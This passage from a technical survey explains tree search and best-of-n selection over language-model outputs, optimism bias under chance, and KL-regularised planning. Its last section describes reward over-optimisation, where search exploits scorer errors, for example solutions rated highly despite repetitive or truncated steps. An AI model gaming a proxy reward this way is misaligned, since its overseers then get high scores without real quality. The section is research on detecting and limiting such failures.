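The program tries B next, although the model gives A more than five times the probability. If the result is 1, B's average rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If the averages for A and B instead stayed at 0.5 and 0.6, the program wouldn't try C until the node had about 150 visits. The prior strongly influences the early search, but its term shrinks as a step collects visits, and the choice then depends mainly on the average result. This shift matters for whether the search maximises expected reward.

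An older rule, known as UCT, has no prior term:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + w × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

The constant w again sets the amount of exploration. This rule gives an unvisited step an infinite score, so the program would try C immediately. The model's probabilities affect the search only through the steps the model proposes, unless the reward also uses them.

### Predicting consequences or observing them

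A planner has to know what each step leads to. In the Game of 24 this is simple arithmetic, but in other tasks the result of a step may be hard to track. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) also used the language model to predict these results. Their method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), uses one prompt to get the next step from the model and another to get a description of the resulting situation. It runs Monte Carlo tree search with the UCT rule over these predicted situations, without interacting with a real environment.

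The main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks between stacks to reach a given arrangement. The program listed the legal moves, and the language model predicted how each would change the stacks. The reward combined the log-probability the model gave to the move with the number of goal conditions the predicted arrangement met. The log-probability brings the behaviour distribution back into the score, after the Trajectory Transformer's reward-ranked beam search had left it out.

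With 20 rounds of search per puzzle, RAP solved 64% of 201 puzzles using LLaMA-33B, an openly available model from Meta. With chain-of-thought prompting instead, GPT-4 solved about 48% and LLaMA-33B about 3%. Search helped a much weaker model overtake GPT-4, although on the longest puzzles it led by only 42% to 40%. Search doesn't account for all of the improvement, since RAP also had a list of legal moves and a program that counted how many goal conditions each arrangement met.

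In one example, chain-of-thought and RAP both began by putting an orange block on a red one, which met one condition of the goal but made another impossible to meet. Chain-of-thought could not go back and change the move, but RAP explored other moves after its first rounds of search.

RAP adapts the reward to the task. For mathematics, each step is a smaller question, and the reward combines the model's judgement of whether that question is useful with how often its sampled answers agree. The value of a step in these problems is the highest average reward on any path that follows it, instead of an average over all those paths. As the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out, one model therefore serves as policy, world model and source of reward. If the model misunderstands the problem in all three roles, nothing inside the search will reveal the mistake.

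*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a search method that uses real feedback instead of predicted consequences. The model can search Wikipedia, browse a shopping site or run code. The program carries out each proposed action and adds the observation to the node before the model rates the node. The rating is also higher for actions that the model proposes repeatedly. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which the program adds to the prompts for later attempts.

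In the programming test, each node was a complete program. The model wrote a few of its own tests, and the reward was the share of them that the program passed. LATS with GPT-4 solved 92.7% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. But Reflexion, an earlier method that revises its attempts using written self-criticism and has no tree, reached 91.0%, so most of the gain on this test came from feedback and revision.

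The tree helped more on a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products, where the score measures how well a purchase matches the customer's request. LATS with GPT-3.5 scored 75.9, compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 independent attempts and 64.2 for Reflexion. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task scored 67.5 but fully satisfied 45% of requests, compared with 38% for LATS.

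LATS has to be able to return to an earlier state. This is easy on a test website, but there is no general way to undo a sent email or a payment. LATS also carries out actions in the environment on branches that the search later rejects. RAP only simulates actions, so its mistakes during planning have no outside effects, but its predictions can be wrong.

### Training the scorer

Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS get ratings by prompting a general-purpose model. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a value function to give the ratings in their system, TS-LLM. They trained it on a language model's own answers, marked right or wrong, much as Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier.

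In the Game of 24, they compared ways of scoring nodes while keeping the breadth-first search and the proposing model, a fine-tuned LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, the same. The search solved 9.2% of puzzles when LLaMA2 was prompted to rate nodes and 21.0% when GPT-3.5 was. It solved 64.8% with the trained value function, although GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model in general. The main bottleneck differed from the one in Yao and colleagues' experiment because fine-tuning had already taught LLaMA2 to propose good steps.

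Feng and colleagues also gave the alternatives about as many tokens as tree search. In the table, independent sampling uses the trained scorer to choose among complete answers. The tree results come from the strongest of the three tree methods that return a single answer.

| Task | Independent sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Game of 24 | 50.6% | 71.3% |
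| Logic puzzles | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Chess endgames | 73.8% | 98.8% |

The tree gave no real advantage on the mathematics problems, but it helped a lot in the chess endgames, which could take up to 50 moves. There, the two AlphaZero-style searches won at least 96.9% of the time, while a breadth-first search that kept only one option won 67.8%. Passing results back up the tree matters more when the consequences of a move appear much later.

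In the Game of 24, the best method also solved more puzzles when more steps were proposed at each node. It solved 43.8% with up to 6 proposed steps per node, 71.3% with 20 and 80.7% with 50. A wider tree includes steps to which the model assigns lower probability, and some solutions depended on them.

Feng and colleagues then trained the language model on the successful answers the search had found, as AlphaZero does with its games. After one round, the model's accuracy without search on the mathematics problems rose from 41.4% to 47.9%. With search and retrained scorers, it reached 56.5%, up from 51.9%. As in the retraining loop for the three-cards game, the model's new behaviour distribution includes some of the selection previously made by the search.

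Many chatbots of the time were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. PPO trains a value model alongside the language model, and developers usually discarded the value model after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over single tokens, a method they called PPO-MCTS.

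For each output token, the program runs up to 50 rounds of search, with the language model's probabilities as the prior in its selection formula. It then chooses a token according to the visit counts. The rewards inside the tree include the KL penalty from training.

One task was to continue a negative text in a positive way. After an opening about fixing "one dangerous situation with one", the trained model's most likely next word was "bad", but the search looked a few words ahead and chose "person". Across the test set, the search raised the share of positive continuations from 52% to 87%. Best-of-50 sampling did not help, at 51%. However, the value model also picked the best of the 50 samples, and a reward model trained to judge complete text might have chosen better.

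The search had a much smaller effect on a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless. Human judges preferred the replies written with search by only about 5 percentage points. Running 50 rounds of search per token also makes generation up to 100 times slower, although the program can reuse part of the tree for the next token. Liu and colleagues warn that the search could lead a model to produce harmful text that it otherwise would not, especially if someone has tampered with the value model.

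The five systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Who proposes steps | Who predicts the consequences | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | The language model | The same model, by writing or checking the steps | The same model, by prompting |
| RAP | The language model, or a list of legal moves | The same model | The same model, plus rules for the task |
| LATS | The language model | Nobody, because the real environment responds | The same model, plus results from the environment |
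| TS-LLM | A fine-tuned language model | The same model, by writing the steps | A trained value function and a scorer for final answers |
| PPO-MCTS | A language model trained by reinforcement learning | Nobody, because a step only adds a token | The value model left over from that training |

### Newer models and the limits of the tree

These results date from 2023, when a typical model rarely checked its own first step. Scores for the newest models on the Game of 24 without an outer tree search are hard to find. The puzzle would also be a poor test of them, because there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to carry out the three steps, and a model that can run code can check them all almost instantly.

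Reasoning models can now do some of what tree search does, such as backtracking and trying alternatives, within a single long answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contrasts the model with GPT-4o, which rarely did either and usually went straight to a solution. R1 did both in its written reasoning and was far better at mathematics. It still sometimes followed wrong lines of reasoning, and the report suggests that voting or Monte Carlo tree search could complement it. A majority vote over many answers raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%.

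Much of the 2026 research on outer trees concerns how much computation they use. The method in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles with about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in the same comparison. It took the better of two independent searches instead of expanding one tree more fully.

Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two newer tree searches on small Llama models, with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. One was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which needs many rounds before its averages become informative. On 74% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model used up a 3,000-token budget without finishing a single answer. Raising the budget from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the smaller model's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.5%.

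The other method saved tokens by merging steps that seemed to have similar meanings. With the smallest budget, it finished an answer on about two thirds of the same problems, but it used only about 2,000 tokens whatever its budget. Merging two steps discards the unexplored branches of one of them, so the program eventually has nothing left to expand. With the smaller model, this happened on 1,308 of 1,319 grade-school problems, and accuracy stayed at around 24%.

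Sharon's analysis explains why such failures are hard to rule out. Classical search algorithms such as A* can guarantee the shortest path to a solution if they never overestimate the remaining distance. A language model's rating is usually a guess at the chance of success, which provides no such guarantee. Expanding the same node twice can also give different steps, so a solution may be missing from the tree because the model didn't propose it that time. Asking for a list of different steps doesn't fully solve this, because models trained to follow instructions tend to return a few likely options.

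## Which of these procedures maximise expected reward?

The Game of 24 involves no chance, so a step that works in the search tree also works when it is actually played. When chance affects the result, a search has to combine the possible outcomes of each action into one score. An expected-reward maximiser averages them, but many of the procedures described so far do something else.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a five-state example small enough to compare the procedures by hand. The agent starts in one state and makes a single choice, which leads to one of the other four. Action 1 gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, an average of 0. Action 2 gives a reward of 6 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 5. The agents in the data chose at random, so each of the four outcomes makes up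 a quarter of the trajectories. Suppose the model has learned these frequencies perfectly.

| Procedure | Chance of choosing action 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the data | 50% | 2.5 |
| Condition on a return of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Condition on a return of 6 | 0% | 5 |
| Keep the best of 8 imagined trajectories | 90% | 0.5 |
| Beam search ranked by reward | 100% | 0 |
| Weight trajectories by exp(return) | 98% | 0.1 |
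| Search that averages over outcomes | 0% | 5 |
| Search that assumes the worst outcome | 0% | 5 |

Conditioning on a return of 10 leads to action 1 because no other action ever yields that return. Beam search ranks action 1 followed by the lucky outcome first, as long as that trajectory is among its candidates. Both procedures have a lower expected reward than plain imitation.

Villaflor and colleagues call this mistake optimism bias. The agent chooses an action for its luckiest outcome, as if it controlled chance. The model's probabilities are all correct, so more data would not change the result. Asking for 6 happens to work, but the operator would need to know in advance that 6 is a better target than 10. Even then, the agent earns 5 on average, less than requested.

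### Why ranking whole trajectories favours luck

A sequence model represents a trajectory's actions and outcomes as tokens and predicts both in the same way, although the agent chooses only the actions. When a program ranks complete trajectories by return, it therefore selects a favourable outcome along with an action, but it can carry out only the action in the real environment.

The Trajectory Transformer's score averages over the possible values of each predicted reward, but only after the model has generated the lucky state. The reward of 10 is then certain, so the averaging has no effect.

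Exponential weighting makes the same mistake in a softer form. The policy π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)) is the best one under a KL penalty only if it controls the whole trajectory. If chance controls part of it, the weighting also changes the odds of chance events. After action 1, the probability of the good outcome rises from one half to almost 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the value that this procedure assigns to an action:

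Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ × log E[exp(V(s′) / λ)]

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, E averages over possible next states, and λ is the penalty coefficient. The exponential makes the best outcome dominate the average. With λ = 1, action 1 gets a value of 9.3 and action 2 gets 5.4, although their true averages are 0 and 5. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that an agent using such values may take extreme risks whenever there is some chance of a high reward.

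Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because it brings the formula closer to a plain average but also pulls the policy back towards the data. In the example, action 1 stays ahead until λ reaches about 8, and no value of λ makes the policy choose action 2 more than about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

The standard correction keeps every chance event at its true probability and lets only the agent's choices vary. In a one-step problem, the best policy then weights each action by the exponential of its *average* return. With λ = 1, this policy chooses action 2 with probability 0.993. If every action has only one possible outcome, the corrected and uncorrected versions are the same, so the flaw doesn't show up in a deterministic test.

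### Driving behind an unpredictable car

Villaflor and colleagues tested the effect in a simple driving simulation. One car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds up. The following car can't tell which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 points if it crashes. The training data came from controllers that varied in aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

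| Method | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
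| Separate models with worst-case search | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When the target return was the highest in the data, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The default beam search, which discards unlikely continuations, did little better than imitation. With weaker filtering, the search sometimes planned for both cars to keep going at full speed, and crashed when the leading car stopped.

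The aggressive search still had a higher average return than the default search, because the extra distance it covered earned more points than it lost in crashes. It was therefore an improvement by expected reward, but its return was about 11 points below that of the best controller, which never crashed.

The second test, NoCrash, used a more realistic simulator, in which a car followed 25 routes through dense suburban traffic. Each method was trained on driving in one simulated town and tested in another. Beam search completed 89.0% of the routes, compared with 95.3% for imitation. The Decision Transformer completed 92.0% with its target return set to the highest in the data and 96.0% with a hand-tuned target. Implicit Q-learning, which doesn't rank trajectories, did best at 99.0%.

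Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism bias caused the extra failures, but this test doesn't isolate it as clearly as the toy task does. The results were also less consistent in a third test, which included motorways and lane changes. Beam search scored 55.7 there, slightly above imitation's 51.7, but completed only 66% of the route distance. The Decision Transformer had fewer collisions than imitation, even with the maximum return as its target.

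### Separating choice from chance

Villaflor and colleagues' own remedy uses two transformers. The policy model predicts what the driver might do, and the world model predicts how traffic might respond. Each takes a short code as an extra input. One policy code might stand for following closely and another for keeping a distance, while the world codes stand for different behaviour by other cars. With up to 16 codes of each kind, the program can simulate all 256 combinations. It then chooses

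maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the predicted return of driving style i in traffic pattern j. For each style, the program finds the worst predicted traffic, and then it picks the style whose worst case is best. On NoCrash this method completed 96.3% of the routes.

In the five-state example, this rule compares −10 with 4 and chooses action 2, as averaging does. But the two rules can differ. If one action pays 100 or 3 with equal probability and another always pays 4, worst-case search chooses the 4, while an expected-reward maximiser chooses the gamble, which is worth 51.5 on average. Worst-case search removes the optimism, but it maximises a more cautious objective than expected reward.

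Another approach keeps conditioning but changes what the operator asks for. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that a perfectly fitted model reliably achieves a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the odds of chance events unchanged:

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal)

In the five-state example, a return of 10 fails this test because it reveals how the coin landed, but an *average* return of 5 passes because it reveals only that the agent chose action 2.

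Their method, ESPER, makes such requests possible in three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into groups. Training penalises it if knowing the group helps another model to predict the next state, so the groups should reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was.
2. A second network learns the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average, which replaces the return that the agent actually earned.

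In the five-state example, every trajectory with action 1 gets the label 0 and every trajectory with action 2 gets the label 5, so an operator who asks for 5 gets action 2.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task with one safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles also gives a reward of 1 half the time. A perfect model of random play that conditions on a reward of 1 therefore picks that gamble a third of the time, for an average return of −0.17. In the experiment, the Decision Transformer achieved a return of −0.02 at best, while ESPER achieved 1.0.

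Another test used a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games, Conservative Q-Learning won 70% and ESPER won 81%. The Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all 5 million steps of data than on 5% of them. Conditioning also let an operator ask ESPER for weaker play and get a win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

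Two quite different behaviours can still have the same average return, and a policy conditioned only on that average may mix them. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) therefore condition on a richer label for the future behaviour. They require the label to carry no information about any reward or next state beyond what the history and current action provide. They criticise Villaflor and colleagues' codes for lacking this constraint. Without it, a code for a driving style may partly record that the car ahead happened not to brake.

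To act, their program samples many labels, estimates the average return for each, and conditions the policy on the label with the highest estimate. This is best-of-n sampling over types of behaviour. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate for each label equals the return the policy earns, provided the models fit perfectly and the environment behaves as it did in the data. The repair thus restores the learned value estimate and the maximisation step that the original Decision Transformer left out.

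A test by Yang and colleagues shows how badly plain conditioning can do even with only two options. The better option gives 1 point 90% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time, but the agents in the data chose the worse one 90% of the time. Each option therefore accounts for 9 successes in every 100 trials. A model conditioned on success picks between them at random and succeeds half the time, while their method comes close to the optimum of 90%. On a slippery grid, its advantage over the Decision Transformer was also largest when the data came from poor play. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the stitching problem.

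Elbaz and Salzman's Portfolio Beam Search penalises uncertain plans to reduce a different risk, that of choosing a plan for which the model lacks data. It was tested on tasks that involved little luck. The penalty increases with distance into the future, so the variance of a reward 15 steps ahead counts for about 35% more than that of an immediate one. In the five-state example, the penalty would have no effect on complete trajectories, because the model's prediction of 10 has no variance once the trajectory includes the lucky state. The search would still choose action 1.

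### When does luck matter for a language model?

If a language model writes every token of a text, the next state is the text so far plus the new token. A program that picks the highest-scoring proof or essay can therefore return exactly that text. So the best-of-n systems for mathematics and programming could rank complete outputs without optimism bias, though their scorers could still be wrong.

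Chance affects the outcome again when part of the text comes from outside the model, such as a customer's reply, a search engine's results or a market price. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where chance matters, because a speaker can't know exactly how the other person will respond.

Suppose a language model has to sell a bicycle. A buyer accepts an asking price of £900 one time in ten and a price of £500 nine times in ten, and otherwise walks away. The model can simulate whole conversations, including the buyer's replies. A program that samples enough of these conversations and keeps the one with the highest income will choose £900, because the buyer accepts that price in some of them. But the average income is £90 at that price, compared with £450 at the lower one. To maximise expected income, the program has to distinguish the seller's tokens from the buyer's and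 average over the buyer's.

Opponents make the problem worse because they choose replies that do damage. Villaflor and colleagues point to earlier experiments with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. MuZero's play collapsed in a version that treated the other chess player as an unknown part of the environment. A chess program needs to assume a strong reply, much as the worst-case search assumes bad traffic.

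Trying actions in the real environment reduces the bias only to the extent that a program tries them often enough to average out luck. If it tries each action in the five-state example once and then repeats the one that gave more reward, it chooses action 1 half the time. If it tries each action 16 times and compares the averages, it chooses action 1 only about one time in 40.

### Tree search and its shrinking penalty

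Monte Carlo tree search scores each branch by the mean result of all visits to it. If the search draws chance events with their true probabilities, the average for action 1 approaches 0 and the average for action 2 approaches 5. For mathematics problems, however, RAP gave a step the value of the best path that follows it. If the branches were outcomes of chance instead of further choices, this rule would give action 1 a value of 10.

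AlphaZero's version of the search also uses the model's probabilities, and the strength of their influence determines how close the search comes to maximising expected reward. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked this out from the selection formula. As before, p is the model's probability, N counts visits and Q is an average result. With A available actions, the argument has three steps:

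1. Describe the search by how it divides its visits: π(a) = (1 + N(s, a)) / (A + N(s)). The formula counts one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero.
2. The selection score then becomes Q(s, a) + λ × p(a | s) / π(a), where λ = c × √N(s) / (A + N(s)) and c is the exploration constant.
3. This score is also the rate at which the quantity Σ π(a) × Q(s, a) − λ × KL(p, π) rises as π(a) increases. Each round therefore adds a visit where it raises that quantity fastest.

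The search thus approximately maximises average value minus a penalty for moving away from the model's probabilities. AlphaZero's designers devised the formula by hand, without this objective in mind. The penalty's weight, λ, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the search gets longer. Grill and colleagues show that UCT, the older rule without a prior, follows the same pattern, but with a different measure of distance and equal starting probabilities for all actions.

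The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in earlier sections, so the solution is slightly different. Suppose the model gives probability 0.99 to a common action and 0.01 to a rare one, and the search estimates their values as 0.5 and 1.0, respectively. In the simpler of the two versions, each action gets a weight of p(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

| Penalty weight λ | Rare action, simpler version | Rare action, AlphaZero's version |
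|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 98% |

With two actions and c = 1, λ is about 0.1 after 100 rounds, 0.05 after 400 and 0.01 after 10,000. A strong penalty keeps the rare action almost as rare as it was in the data, but with a weak penalty the search chooses that action nearly every time and the behaviour distribution has little effect.

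The table describes a search that already knows both values, but finding them can take a long time. If untried actions start with an average of 0, a search with c = 1 wouldn't try the rare action until about round 2,700. A short search may therefore stay close to the data only because it hasn't tried the rare action. Grill and colleagues regard this slowness as a weakness. Their modified AlphaZero computes the solution to the penalised problem directly from the value estimates and uses it in place of the visit counts. It outperformed the original on several tasks, especially when the search was short.

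AlphaZero also trains its network to imitate the results of its searches, and the next search then starts from the new probabilities. The penalty therefore limits how far the probabilities move in each round but not how far they move in total, so enough rounds lead to the same result as a search with no penalty. In the simpler version, if the values stay the same, two rounds of search and imitation with λ = 0.1 have the same effect as one search with λ = 0.05. The probability of the rare action rises from 1% to 60% after the first round and to 99.6% after the second.

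### Keeping the penalty on purpose

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used the penalty to make programs play like people, whereas most designers of game-playing programs want the influence of the data to fade. They began with networks that imitated human chess and Go players and added a tree search of 50 rounds. One chess network correctly predicted 53.2% of the moves of fairly strong amateurs. A moderate search raised this to 54.3%, but a weaker pull towards the network's probabilities lowered it to 52.4%. The moderate search presumably improved the predictions because people also look ahead.

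The combination also played much better. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the network without search while predicting human moves more accurately. In these games, play could move towards higher reward and stay close to human behaviour, up to a point.

Jacob and colleagues then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and move at the same time. Ordinary tree search doesn't work with simultaneous moves, so they developed a method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants to maximise

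expected score − λ × KL(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy and τ is an imitation of human play, called the anchor. The program repeatedly updates every player's policy in response to the others. In a version of the game without conversation, λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, the program scored about 5% more than the same search without any penalty, and it also predicted people better.

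In Diplomacy, a penalty on maximising the score can raise the score, because a player's result depends on how the others respond and a program that ignores human conventions makes a poor ally. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier program, trained only by playing against itself, that became superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did badly with human-like players in the full game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues added a human anchor to this kind of training and entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two versions had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

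Cicero, a system from Meta, used the same idea in the full game, where players negotiate in private messages. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 anonymous online games, while its human opponents averaged 12.4%. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, but a separate planner decided what to do. The planner predicted the other players' moves with piKL and then chose the action with the highest value of

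u(a) + λ × log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected score of action a given those predictions, τ(a) is the probability that a human in the same position and conversation would choose it, and λ is 0.003.

Cicero maximises expected reward with a small penalty for departing from human play. If scores run from 0 to 1, an action that humans choose a hundred times less often than another needs only about 0.014 more expected score to be preferred. The designers used a larger penalty when predicting other players, who were more likely to follow human habits, and a smaller one for Cicero's own actions, so that it had more freedom to avoid typical human mistakes.

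Cicero's planner also avoids optimism bias, because it averages over what the other players might do. Their messages affect its predictions but do not determine them. In one example, Cicero proposes a truce with England, and England agrees if Cicero moves its armies away from two territories. A planner that ranked imagined games by their best result could pick one in which England keeps its word. Cicero rejects the condition and keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them would leave the territories open to attack.

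Training could have eroded the human influence, as repeated rounds of search and imitation do in AlphaZero. Cicero's training procedure prevented this by keeping the anchor fixed throughout self-play, so the planner was always penalised for moving away from the original model of human play rather than from its own latest policy.

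## What happens when the search is strong and its score is wrong?

Cicero's planner worked towards a score defined by the rules of Diplomacy. Most scorers instead estimate something harder to measure, such as whether an answer is helpful, and a search that tries enough candidates will find some that the scorer overrates. Beyond some point, real results can get worse as the score rises, which is called over-optimisation. This can happen even without a reward, when the score is just the probability the model gives to a text.

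### The most probable translation

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) uses an exact search to measure how often beam search misses the most probable translation under a neural network. Each extra token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The exact search can therefore drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete translation so far, and still be sure of finding the most probable one.

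They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. The BLEU score measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. This can happen because the probability of a translation shrinks with each token. If a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7 at each token, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.1% is more probable. Sampling from such a model would produce the empty translation once in a thousand tries, but exact search would return it every time, so a small prediction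 error is enough to ruin the search's output.

Weaker searches had been hiding the error in the score. Beam search drops the empty translation early, in favour of more probable beginnings, so it never compares it with the finished long translations. Widening the beam to 100 removed few of the search errors and lowered the BLEU score, because the translations became too short. In the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality likewise peaks at a beam width of 10. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the standard system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

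A better model produced empty translations less often, for 25.8% of sentences. Banning very short translations did not solve the problem, because many of the translations that exact search selected were then only slightly longer than the minimum. But when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. So strong search did no harm once they had removed the error it had exploited.

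### Two kinds of scoring error

Learned scorers have errors too, and how much damage a search does depends on the kind of error. Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One scorer adds random noise, of the same size, to every rating. Another is exact, except that one output in 10,000, of only average quality, gets a false top score. Best-of-n then returns outputs with the following average true quality:

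| Samples | Noisy scorer | Scorer with rare false top scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The noisy scorer always gives the winner too high a score. With 100 samples, the winning score averages 3.5 and the true quality 1.8. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. More sampling still helps with this scorer. The second scorer looks better in every test up to 1,000 samples, but beyond that its selections become worthless.

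*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces this overestimation to 1993 work on value functions and treats best-of-n as a one-step beam search. A deeper search selects on noisy scores at every step, so it has more chances to follow an overestimate. Earlier work on planning with learned value functions had found that deeper tree search can make the resulting policy worse.

### The curves of 2022

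The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

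The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

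The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 6 nats, or about 1,100 samples, the gain would disappear at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion samples. An operator would therefore waste a lot of computing time before best-of-n made answers worse than unselected ones. The reinforcement learning formula returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, but more training can reach that point without billions of samples per answer.

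The gold score declined less with larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same gain. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. This counts against the view, from the debate about RLHF, that selection is generally safer. However, the gold model is a neural network much like the proxies and may share some of their errors, so the curves could understate how much overoptimisation would occur with human judges.

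The type of noise in the table's first column can't explain the fall, because with that noise alone the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may rate length highly even where extra length no longer helps. Collecting new labels during optimisation should reduce this error. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model in k equal stages adds β × d × log k to the final score in reinforcement learning.

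*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them too.

### Scoring every step

Cobbe and colleagues had earlier seen a similar failure with their verifier for mathematics problems. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

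*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested stronger searches on mathematics, using a scorer that rates each step of a solution. It compared best-of-n, beam search over whole steps, and lookahead search. Lookahead search simulates a few further steps before rating each candidate, much as Monte Carlo tree search does, but without the random exploration.

Beam search beat best-of-n when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it could end up doing worse. More beam search lowered accuracy on easy problems but kept helping on problems of medium difficulty, where the model seldom found a correct solution by itself. Some of the highest-rated solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, the most powerful optimiser of the three, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

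The pattern makes sense if the scorer has a fixed set of errors. On an easy problem, most samples are already right, so search has little to gain and can still find a mistake that the scorer rates highly. On a harder problem, search can find enough correct steps to outweigh such mistakes.

### How far should a search go?

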